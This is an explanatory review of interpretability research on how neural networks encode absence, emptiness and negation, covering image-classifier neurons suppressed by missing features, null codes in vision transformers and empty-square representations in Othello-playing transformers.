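# How neural networks represent absence, emptiness and negation

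## What it means for a network to represent that something is absent

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives. Nobody chooses what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, and the field of interpretability tries to work this out after training. Most of its results concern things that are present in the input, such as a neuron that responds to dog snouts, but networks also have to handle absence. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game needs to represent that a square is empty. An image search for "a street with no cars" returns the wrong pictures if the network drops the "no", and a chatbot asked about a person who never existed has no facts about that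 person to draw on.

The absence of something might leave no trace in a network's activations, or it might produce activity of its own. If a lack of knowledge produces activity, a monitor can look for that activity. Otherwise, the monitor can only look for the knowledge itself and fail to find it.

### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input, or the list of those numbers for a whole layer. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

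*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave this picture the form that most later work uses. A feature is a property of the input. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If "elephant" has the direction (1, 0) and "indoors" has (0, 1), then the activation (3, 2) represents a strong elephant signal and a weaker indoors signal. A feature represented by a single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis.

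The linear representation hypothesis sometimes fails. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It concludes that the hypothesis only makes sense for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

Most language models today are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and a small sub-network called an MLP transforms the stream at its own position. Both add their output to the stream. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes this structure for a model that plays Othello. The MLP contains a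 nonlinear function, whose input is called the pre-activation. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Three tools recur throughout the field:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect activations h from inputs with and without some property, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes out positive for one group and negative for the other.
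- An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, for instance by adding a direction or deleting one, and the researcher watches what happens to the output.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the usual design each feature's strength is zero or positive, never negative.

### Denied, or never mentioned

A window is present in "The room had a window", stated to be absent in "The room had no window" and not mentioned in "The room had a low ceiling". The third sentence doesn't mean "no window", because the room it describes may still have one.

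Whether an omission from a record means absence depends on the setting. In a closed setting the record is complete, so anything it leaves out is absent. A railway timetable is closed, and so is a full list of moves in a board game. In Othello, apart from the four squares filled at the start, a square is empty if no move on the list was played there. Ordinary text is an open setting, since no writer lists everything that is true. A photograph is closed about what is visible in its frame, but its caption is open. This complicates learning from the pair, because the caption may omit objects that the photograph shows.

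Some inputs record an absence explicitly, so the network receives it like any other input and doesn't have to infer it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that data tables may record both presence and absence, as when a column for fever contains "no".

In a closed setting such as a board game, "denied" and "not mentioned" are equivalent, so an experiment there cannot show which of the two a signal tracks. The result needs a further test before anyone applies it to prose.

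### Four ways to carry an absence

Suppose a space has just two neurons, and the first has the value 3 when a concept is present. The network could do at least four things when the concept is absent.

| Code | Present | Stated to be absent | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero code | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Signed code | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Separate absence feature | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
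| Default-on feature | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

In a **zero code**, the only mark of absence is that the "present" feature is inactive. Much theory assumes this kind of code. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defines a linear representation as a sum of directions whose strengths are never negative and almost all zero for any one input. This is efficient because a sentence about a window needs no active features to mark the absence of elephants, tax law and nearly everything else. But a zero code can't distinguish between denying that something is present and not mentioning it.

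A **signed code** puts presence and absence at opposite ends of one direction, with inputs that don't bear on the question in the middle. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes an axis of this shape, with typical birds at the positive extreme, typical fish at the negative extreme and a rose near zero. The example shows only the geometry, not a code for absence, because being a fish involves more than not being a bird. A single neuron can also use a signed code if its activation function allows negative values. Hesse and colleagues note that such a neuron could equally well put absence at the positive end, and the activation function alone isn't enough to tell which end represents absence.

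A negative activation is weak evidence that a network uses a signed code for presence and absence until someone checks whether the negative direction represents another feature. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. At one setting, the network represented four features in two dimensions by arranging them in pairs, with the two members of each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. In a network like that, (−3, 0) might mean that a bridge is present, not that an elephant is absent.

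A **separate absence feature** is a neuron or direction that becomes active when a concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues prove by construction that networks can implement one. The new neuron needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive input to activate it when the concept is missing. Let p be the strength of "window" and c the strength of another concept, such as "this text lists the parts of the room". A neuron that computes ReLU(c − p) outputs 3 when c is 3 and p is 0, and outputs 0 when both are 3 or both are 0. It therefore represents a list of the room's parts that doesn't include a window.

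If c is replaced with a constant, the result is a **default-on feature**. ReLU(3 − p) outputs 3 for every input without a window, and a window switches it off. Hesse and colleagues say the constant push could come from the neuron's own bias (a learned constant) or from features that occur in nearly all inputs.

Their term "encoded absence" covers both of these. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. The definition's strength is that it is causal, but it does not specify what the neuron does when the concept is irrelevant to the input.

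A network can use different codes for absence at different layers. In the construction just described, the earlier layer uses a zero code for the window, and the next layer converts it into a feature for the window's absence.

### Zero or negative depends on where zero is

The table above assumes a fixed origin at (0, 0), but researchers routinely move the origin by subtracting the mean activation before an analysis. Suppose the activation's projection on a concept's direction is 3 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, the mean projection is 1.5, and subtracting it gives +1.5 and −1.5, which looks like a signed code. If the concept is present in one input out of ten, the mean is 0.3 and the values become 2.7 and −0.3, which looks much more like a zero code. The same network can therefore appear to use either code, depending on how often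 the concept occurs in the sample.

Raw activations do not cluster around zero, so researchers have good reason to subtract a baseline from them. To isolate a concept such as "Jupiter", *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average activation over 100 baseline words. "Without Jupiter" then means "like the average of those 100 words". This baseline is reasonable, but others are possible.

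*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction found for a property can depend heavily on what the property is compared with. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" sets a property against its opposite, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" sets the property against its absence, and this gives a different direction. The average activation of the neutral sentences need not be zero.

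The same group also measured the effect of moving the zero point. They extracted the 20 directions that best summarise a model's activations on positive reviews, then checked how much of the positive–negative difference in unseen reviews those directions preserve. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the directions preserved 52.3% of the difference when the group measured activations from the positive reviews' own mean, and 78.1% when they measured from a centre shared with the negative reviews.

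Some concepts can't be compared with an opposite. Drawing on earlier work, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes contrasts such as male and female from properties such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite. Most questions about absence concern properties like these.

A probe cannot settle where zero lies, however accurate it is. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the formal reason. Add the same vector t to every activation. Differences between activations stay as they were, because t cancels. The probe's verdicts also stay as they were, because its constant can absorb the shift:

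w·(h + t) + (b − w·t) = w·h + b

In the example with 3 and 0, a probe with a threshold of 1.5 makes the same decisions as one with a threshold of 0 on the centred values. Both score 100%, so neither result is evidence for one code over the other.

The computation that comes next fixes the origin. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(p − 1), where p is the projection. It outputs 2 when p is 3, but 0 for any p below 1, so its output is the same at 0 and −3. A second neuron that computes ReLU(−p − 1) outputs 0 when p is 3 or 0, but 2 when p is −3. Only a network with the second neuron uses the negative side. To test whether a network does, researchers can push the projection from 0 down to −3 in the running model and see whether anything changes.

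The anchor also matters for the definition of encoded absence. Hesse and colleagues extend this definition from neurons to directions, so that a direction encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the projection on it. But whenever a concept raises the projection on one direction, it lowers the projection on the opposite direction, which therefore meets the definition even in a pure zero code. For directions, then, the definition is informative only if the network responds to the opposite direction in its own right.

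*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) shows how misleading the choice of zero can be in real transformers. In Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the median MLP hidden unit was active at only 7.6% of text positions, against 48% in an untrained copy, so training had made the units off by default. Tuomi found that a component of the residual stream common to all ordinary text suppressed them, with about 50 times the influence of the units' own biases. Deleting this component in the running model multiplied strong firing roughly ninefold at one layer, while deleting the same amount along a random direction did very little.

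That component is the mean of the activations. Researchers subtract this mean in their analysis, which leaves the model itself unchanged but removes the term that explains why the units are off. Tuomi found the mechanism in six of eight further models. The exceptions were the two from the OPT family, where an opposing constant cancels it.

An inactive feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may reflect how the SAE handles the mean activation rather than what is in the input. The mean activation contributes to each feature's pre-activation, and if that contribution is negative enough, the feature never activates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in an SAE for the protein model ESM3, about 75% of features had died this way by the end of standard training, but almost none had when the SAE started from centred activations.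 Tuomi notes that the effect was small in the language models tested.

It also matters whether a researcher measures a neuron before or after the ReLU. A neuron that another concept has pushed down to −5 and a neuron that received no input both have an activation of 0 after the ReLU, although their pre-activations differ. Hesse and colleagues criticize methods that read activations only after the ReLU because these methods cannot distinguish inhibited neurons from ones that were not activated.

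### Lacking a fact, registering the lack, and declining to answer

Missing knowledge is an unusual kind of absence because the gap is in the weights, not the input. Three separate things may be true when a language model is asked where an obscure footballer was born. The model may lack the fact, meaning that its weights don't contain what it needs to produce the right town. Some activation may differ reliably between questions the model can answer and questions it can't, which would be an internal signal of the lack. The model may also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

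Lacking a fact, carrying an internal signal of that lack and declining to answer can each occur without the others. A model can lack the fact, carry no signal of the lack and confabulate, giving a fluent, confident and wrong answer. It can also carry the signal and confabulate anyway, and someone monitoring the activations could then catch the error even though it isn't apparent from the answer. A model can also decline a question it could have answered, perhaps because training taught it to decline whenever a name looks unusual.

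A language model always assigns probabilities to possible next words, even when it has no active representation of the answer. If the only trace of a missing birthplace is that no birthplace feature is active, something else must make "I don't know" more likely than the name of a plausible town. Of the four codes, a zero code can't do this, but a default-on feature could favour declining to answer until evidence of knowledge switches it off. Researchers studying how models handle unknown names have looked for such a feature.

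Training text is also an open setting, so a footballer may exist even if a model has learned nothing about them. "I don't know" is therefore a different answer from "no such person exists".

### What would count as evidence for each code

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that papers often conflate: that a linear probe can read a property from the activations, and that the model uses that representation to produce its output. Probes provide evidence only for the first claim, which is why Nanda and colleagues call probing correlational. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that a probe can separate classes even when there is no consistent direction that a researcher could use to change one class into another. A probe for "absent" might therefore work well even if the model has no absence direction.

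Interventions can test the claim that a network uses a representation, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that they do so for a particular behaviour on a particular range of inputs. They also need the right comparison group. A probe given only inputs where the concept is present and inputs where it is absent will succeed under all four codes in the table. Telling the codes apart requires inputs where the concept never comes up.

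If a network uses a zero code, denied and unmentioned concepts should give the same projection, and lowering that projection should have no effect. This code is the hardest to establish because one must also show that nothing else in the network marks the absence, and a poor search could miss such a marker.

If a network uses a signed code, unmentioned concepts should fall between present and denied ones. Shifting the representation of a neutral input toward the denied side should make the model behave as if the text had contained the denial. If the network instead has a separate absence feature, that feature should be active when the text denies the concept and inactive when the text doesn't mention it. Deleting the feature should weaken the effect of a denial without changing how the model handles present things.

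A default-on feature should be active on neutral inputs, including ones with almost no content, and become less active when the concept appears. If the model relies on the feature, deleting it should make the model act as though the concept were present. With the obscure footballer, the model would then name a town.

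## Image-model neurons that fire when something is missing

A photograph's contents are fixed, so image classifiers are a convenient place to look for neurons that respond to absence. Hesse and colleagues looked first in networks small enough to examine weight by weight, then in standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

Their definition of an encoded absence compares a neuron's activation f on two versions of the same input. Let x be everything else in the image, and let C be 1 if the concept is there and 0 if it isn't. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context x, if

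f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

The context is part of the definition because a neuron can meet the condition in one image and fail it in another.

### A worked example

Suppose one neuron outputs a = 1 when an image contains an Irish setter's coat, and another outputs b = 1 when it contains a spaniel's snout. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(2a − 3b). This example follows the construction in Hesse and colleagues' proof, with the coat supplying the positive input.

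| Setter's coat (a) | Spaniel's snout (b) | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the snout to an image with the coat lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0, so in this context the neuron encodes the absence of a spaniel's snout. In an image without the coat, adding the snout lowers the pre-activation from 0 to −3 but leaves the output at 0, so the neuron meets the definition only if we measure it before the ReLU.

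An output of 2 implies that the snout is missing, but a picture that includes the snout and a picture of a teapot both give 0. A later layer therefore can't always determine from this neuron alone whether the snout is absent.

The definition also sets no minimum for the suppression. A neuron that computes ReLU(2a − 0.5b) qualifies because its output drops from 2 to 1.5 when the snout appears, even if later layers respond the same way to both values. A neuron can therefore be suppressed by a concept without representing the concept's absence in a form that the rest of the network uses.

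Negative weights aren't necessary for a snout to suppress a neuron. Hesse and colleagues describe an alternative in which the snout excites every other neuron in the layer, and a normalisation step then reduces the activation of the one neuron that got no extra input.

### A fly's motion detector and a green pixel

Rightward motion excites some neurons in a fruit fly's visual system, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator expands in the fly's view, producing motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition stops these neurons from responding as they would to plain rightward motion. The standard model of this circuit, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, subtracts the signal for one direction from the signal for the other.

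Hesse and colleagues built this detector as a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces a map of activations called a channel. The first layer compares two successive video frames and has one channel for each direction of motion. One output subtracts the right-to-left channel from the left-to-right channel, so it fires for left-to-right motion only when there isn't matching motion the other way. A second output averages the two channels. The group set these weights by hand, so the detector doesn't show what training produces, but it is useful for checking explanation methods because exactly how it works is known.

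They then trained a network of similar size on 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to classify each image by whether it had one. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from the channel that responds to green. Adding a green pixel lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average. Training didn't always succeed, and the group reported the best of five runs, so the result shows only that training can produce this circuit.

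The network has no biases, so a completely black image would give 0 at this output even though it contains no green pixel. Other pixels have to raise the output, so it is closer to a separate absence feature than to a default-on feature.

The other output had roughly mirrored weights, so pixels that weren't green lowered it, even though their number carried no information about the right answer. By the definition, this output encodes the absence of red pixels. So a network can encode an absence that is no use in the task, as a by-product of the weights it learned.

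### Why the usual explanation methods miss absences

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Integrated Gradients, which Hesse and colleagues used most, compares the image with a baseline such as an all-black picture. For a weighted sum like 2a − 3b, it credits each input with its weight times its value. If an image shows only the setter's coat, the coat gets +2 and the snout gets −3 × 0 = 0. The snout's absence is essential to the output, but a missing snout has no pixels to receive the credit.

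On an image with both, the snout gets an attribution of −3. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. To explain "Irish setter", one runs the method for the setter output on pictures of spaniels. Strongly negative regions may contain features whose absence the network encodes.

The other common method is to find the images that activate a neuron most. For ReLU(2a − 3b), these are pictures of setters without spaniels, and someone looking at them would conclude that the neuron detects setters. Finding the images that minimise the pre-activation would correct this, because here they would show spaniel snouts. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, which is a broader reason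 to distrust the top images.

The standard methods found only the source of positive input in both the fly detector and the green-pixel network, while the modified methods found the suppressing motion in the first and the green pixel in the second. Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which swaps regions between two images until the predicted class changes. It picked out the green pixel but couldn't show whether a network uses the pixel's presence or its absence.

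Negative attribution is only suggestive evidence, because the method is noisy. In the classifier ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found an average negative attribution of 178 for images containing the patches that activated each channel least, compared with 112 for randomly chosen images.

### Pasting patches into photographs

To test whether ordinary classifiers encode absences, the group collected the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classification stage. They then pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image. Some patches were random, and others were the ones that activate the channel most or least on their own. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and treats each tile as a token.

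| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation. Random patches with similarly abrupt edges had little effect, so the drop isn't just a reaction to an unusual rectangle in the corner. Larger patches had a larger effect, and at 64 × 64 pixels VGG19's average fell to −0.38. In ResNet-50, the suppression was strong in the first and last of the four stages tested and much weaker in the middle two.

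The change in ViT-B/16 is smaller and harder to interpret. The patches barely changed the activation at the model's classification token, so Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest activation at any token instead. A patch can lower that minimum just by having a low activation at its own position, without suppressing activation elsewhere.

The convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem because the reported number is an average over all positions. Negative values under the patch lower the average even if the dog in the middle of the picture activates the channel as strongly as before. The average in VGG19 is negative, so the measurement includes values that the next ReLU would set to zero, and some of the drop may never reach the classification stage.

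Another experiment on ResNet-50 tested whether this suppression changes the model's predictions. For each correctly classified image, the group found the most important channel and pasted eight of its least activating patches around the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of images, against 8% with random patches. Most of that effect comes from what the patches contain, since a pasted spaniel is evidence for "spaniel". When the group prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress, predictions changed in 8.2% of images, against 3.5% with random patches. This second comparison better estimates the effect of suppression alone, which is real but small, although patches chosen for several channels at once might have a larger effect.

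Hesse and colleagues also counted the channels whose least activating patches had a statistically significant effect compared with random ones. The effect was significant in all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16, and they concluded that most channels encode absences. But a search through thousands of photographs for the patches that activate a channel least will almost always find some that lower its activation more than random patches do. The counts therefore show that suppression is widespread, but they don't show that each of these channels functions to register an absence.

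### Similar breeds, and suppression without a purpose

To work out what the suppression is for, the group picked ResNet-50 channels that contribute strongly to a particular class and compared the patches that activate each channel most with those that activate it least. Channels that respond to one dog breed were often suppressed by features of similar breeds. For example, one channel that supports "Border collie" is activated by collie features and suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large long-haired dog. The group suggests that this helps with fine distinctions, though it isn't needed to tell a dog from a car. If a collie's snout is hidden, "Border collie" is still a safe guess when nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger.

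The evidence for this pattern is qualitative. Hesse and colleagues published examples for three channels, and for each they selected by hand three similar-looking patches out of eight. The full sets for the two channels they show in detail are more mixed.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found a less consistent pattern in an older classifier, InceptionV1. In its first layer, the images that most inhibit a feature look like opposites of those that excite it, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the pairing looks arbitrary. People who were shown images that excite a feature could learn to pick out the image that most inhibits it for the first layer, but not for later ones. Hamblin and colleagues tested a broad sample of features, while Hesse and colleagues chose channels that matter for a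 particular class, so suppression by similar classes may be common among such channels without being the general rule.

Hamblin and colleagues also question what a minimum-activation image can reveal. A ReLU outputs 0 whether its input is −1 or −100, so training does not push a neuron's input as low as possible. Inhibition is useful when something else in the image would otherwise activate the neuron, as in the last row of the worked example. They therefore study images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. The patch experiment partly addresses this objection, because it adds the suppressing patches to images that already excite the channel.

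Negative weights can also cancel interference between features that overlap in superposition, a role unrelated to any absence. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six unrelated numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, the inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition was at least as strong as the excitation. Too much inhibition does no harm because a ReLU sets anything below zero to zero. A neuron in a large classifier could therefore meet the definition of encoded absence for a concept unrelated to its function.

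### "AND NOT" as a label for a neuron

Mu and Andreas (2020) had already used "not" to describe image neurons in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, but in a different sense. They described each neuron with a logical formula. To find it, they marked the pixels where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for a combination of human-labelled regions that matched those pixels. They scored each match by dividing the area the two shared by the area that either covered. One neuron in a scene classifier scored 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of the 88 neurons whose formulas they judged meaningful, 10 had this "AND NOT" form.

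The formula describes where the neuron is active but doesn't show what lowers its activation. A detector for muddy brown water would get the same label whether or not blue suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues tested whether the "NOT" concept lowers activation by pasting in patches that contained it. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches in the same channels. In ResNet-50, there was no difference.

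The method also can't express the suppression between dog breeds. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) shows that "AND NOT" removes only pixels that carry both labels. No pixel belongs to both a setter and a spaniel, so "setter AND NOT spaniel" covers the same pixels as "setter", and the paper's search algorithm discards such formulas as duplicates. The paper also reports that, where labels do overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the usual search method were not the best available.

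### Removing a shortcut that depends on absence

Encoded absences matter in practice when models learn shortcuts. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to coloured patches, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

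A known remedy adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the correct output, here "benign", gets attribution from pixels inside the patch. This discourages the model from using the patch as evidence for "benign". But the model can still use the patch as evidence against "malignant", and a missing patch then favours "malignant". The group therefore added a second penalty, on the attribution that the "malignant" output gets from the same pixels:

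loss = classification error + λ × (|attribution for "benign"| + |attribution for "malignant"|)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalties. The table gives average accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
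| Penalty on presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With the bias inverted, the second model did worse than guessing and recognised 17% of the malignant lesions that had a patch. Someone who tested it only on images without patches would think the remedy had mostly worked. The second penalty raised the recognition rate for malignant lesions with a patch to 43% and average accuracy to 0.59.

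In the inverted test, the third model still misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions with a patch, which is the dangerous kind of error. This result doesn't support Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the bias was successfully removed. They based that conclusion on the model's score of 0.81 on images without patches, which equals the score of a model trained without the bias. The second penalty also raised accuracy on the inverted test when the bias affected only half of the training images, from 0.46 to 0.64. The gain was smaller in a vision transformer, from 0.56 to 0.60.

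The skin-lesion and green-pixel experiments also test the pasted-patch method. Because the group knew how the data were made, they could add the concept in the same way and compare the result with a pasted patch. For the green pixel, both methods lowered the output to −0.11. For the skin lesions, the output started at −0.06 and fell to −0.73 with the properly generated patch and to −0.98 with the pasted one. Pasting moved the output in the right direction but overstated the drop by more than a third. The same comparison can't be made with ImageNet photographs, because nobody has a procedure for adding a spaniel's snout to a picture without changing anything else.

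### A shared code for uninformative regions

*A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks* (Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues, 2024) describes activity that marks regions of an image with nothing useful for identifying the main object, whereas an encoded absence concerns a particular concept. The researchers examined three vision transformers and ConvNext, a modern convolutional network. Partway through each network, the activations at some locations abruptly became sparse, with a few very large values and the rest close to zero. These locations were mostly in backgrounds and large areas of uniform texture.

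The pattern was nearly the same whatever the background showed. In a transformer trained to match images with captions, the sparsest activations from 500 images, one per image, had an average correlation of 0.996 with each other. The averages for the other two transformers were 0.927 and 0.979. In ConvNext, the pattern was mostly confined to a single channel. The sparsest vectors in the caption-trained transformer were also the largest, whereas a zero code would leave uninformative regions with little activity.

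Robinson and colleagues suggest that the large numbers can mask whatever else is represented at the same location. Before each attention or MLP step, a transformer divides the vector at each location by its own standard deviation. If a vector has 99 entries of about ±1 and one entry of 50, the standard deviation is about 5, so the division shrinks the differences among the other 99 entries to a fifth of their size.

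The group identified the background locations by inspection and didn't test what happens when the pattern is removed. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, intervened on what seems to be a closely related phenomenon, background tokens with unusually large vectors. They traced these tokens in the OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's ImageNet performance by about 20%, but moving their activity to an extra token outside the image did no harm. The model's performance therefore depends on this activity, but the activity doesn't have to be at the background locations.

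Jiang and colleagues also found that the tokens carry substantial information. In DINOv2, another vision transformer, a linear probe on one of them identified the image's class with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a token from the middle of the picture. Earlier experiments that *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises found the reverse for local detail, with probes doing poorly at recovering such tokens' positions or original pixels. The tokens have lost much of the information about their own part of the image and carry information about the whole image instead. This is compatible with the near-identical patterns that Robinson and colleagues measured, because a few huge shared values dominate the correlation while smaller values can still vary from image to image.

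A newer paper, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Varma and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the largest background tokens of DINOv2-small and found mainly features for background and texture. Removing the five most active features changed the model's final representation by only 0.31%. But earlier work reported the unusually large tokens in much bigger versions of DINOv2, while Varma and colleagues took the largest 2.37% of tokens in the small one, so the two sets of tokens may not be the same phenomenon. Removing five features is also a much weaker intervention than silencing the neurons that create the tokens, as Jiang and colleagues did.

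## Empty squares in Othello-playing models

Othello is a two-player board game with 64 squares and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Discs never leave the board, so an occupied square never becomes empty.

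In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four centre squares are full from the start. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. No token shows the board, names a colour or means "empty".

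The model's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A legal move requires an empty square, so the model must somehow tell empty squares from occupied ones, given a list of only the occupied ones.

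### From nonlinear to linear probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes (small networks with one hidden layer) misclassified as few as 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in a copy they trained. Their probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer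 to 99.5% after the sixth.

The new labels change how the probe describes occupied squares, but "empty" means the same under both schemes. Li and colleagues had already noted that a linear function of the moves can separate empty squares from occupied ones, and they considered this too easy to be worth its own probe. If x is 1 when the list of moves contains D3 and 0 when it doesn't, then 1 − x is 1 exactly when D3 is empty. Because the task is so easy, Nanda and colleagues were able to trace how the model does it.

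### How the model finds the empty squares

Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at the latest move encodes only that move and its position in the move list. A linear probe at that point classified squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy. Guessing "empty" for every playable square in the first half of the game and "occupied" in the second half, which requires only the move count, is right about 75% of the time.

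The first attention layer then brings in the earlier moves:

1. The model converts each move m, such as D3, into a vector Emb[m].
2. An attention head multiplies this vector by two learned matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the residual streams of later moves. Nanda and colleagues call the result PLAYED, so PLAYED(m) = Emb[m] × V × O.
3. At the latest move, the stream therefore receives a PLAYED vector for each earlier move that the heads attend to. It receives nothing for squares where nobody has played.

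If this is how the model tracks empty squares, the PLAYED vector for D3 should point in the opposite direction to the probe's "D3 is empty" vector. Nanda and colleagues compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average across the 60 squares was −0.862. The probe's accuracy after the first attention layer was 98.9%.

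This comparison uses only the model's weights, so the group also tested the model as it ran. They took 4,569 partial games that included a particular move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They then measured how much each first-layer head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Different heads mattered depending on who had played A4, because some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues name five such heads in the first layer, and Hazineh and colleagues also found five, out of eight, in their own copy of the model. Finding the empty squares takes both kinds of head, because a move by either player fills a square.

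Working out a disc's colour takes longer because the disc may flip several times after it is placed. This is probably why the three-way probe keeps improving until the sixth layer, while emptiness is almost fully readable after the first attention step.

### Erasing a disc

To test whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues "erased" discs. They added the probe's "empty" vector for an occupied square to the residual stream at every layer, without changing the list of moves. If the model uses the vector as the probe does, its predictions should match the legal moves on a board without that disc.

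The group ran 1,000 test cases. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when they left the activations alone. An older method, which adjusts the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe changes its classification, averaged 0.11 errors.

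The intervention worked only when it was applied to several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the change, or that the model may partly undo the change.

Hazineh and colleagues trained an Othello model with only one layer and found that a linear probe could still recover the board well. Changing this board representation didn't have the expected effect on the model's predicted moves, but it did in a four-layer model with one attention head per layer.

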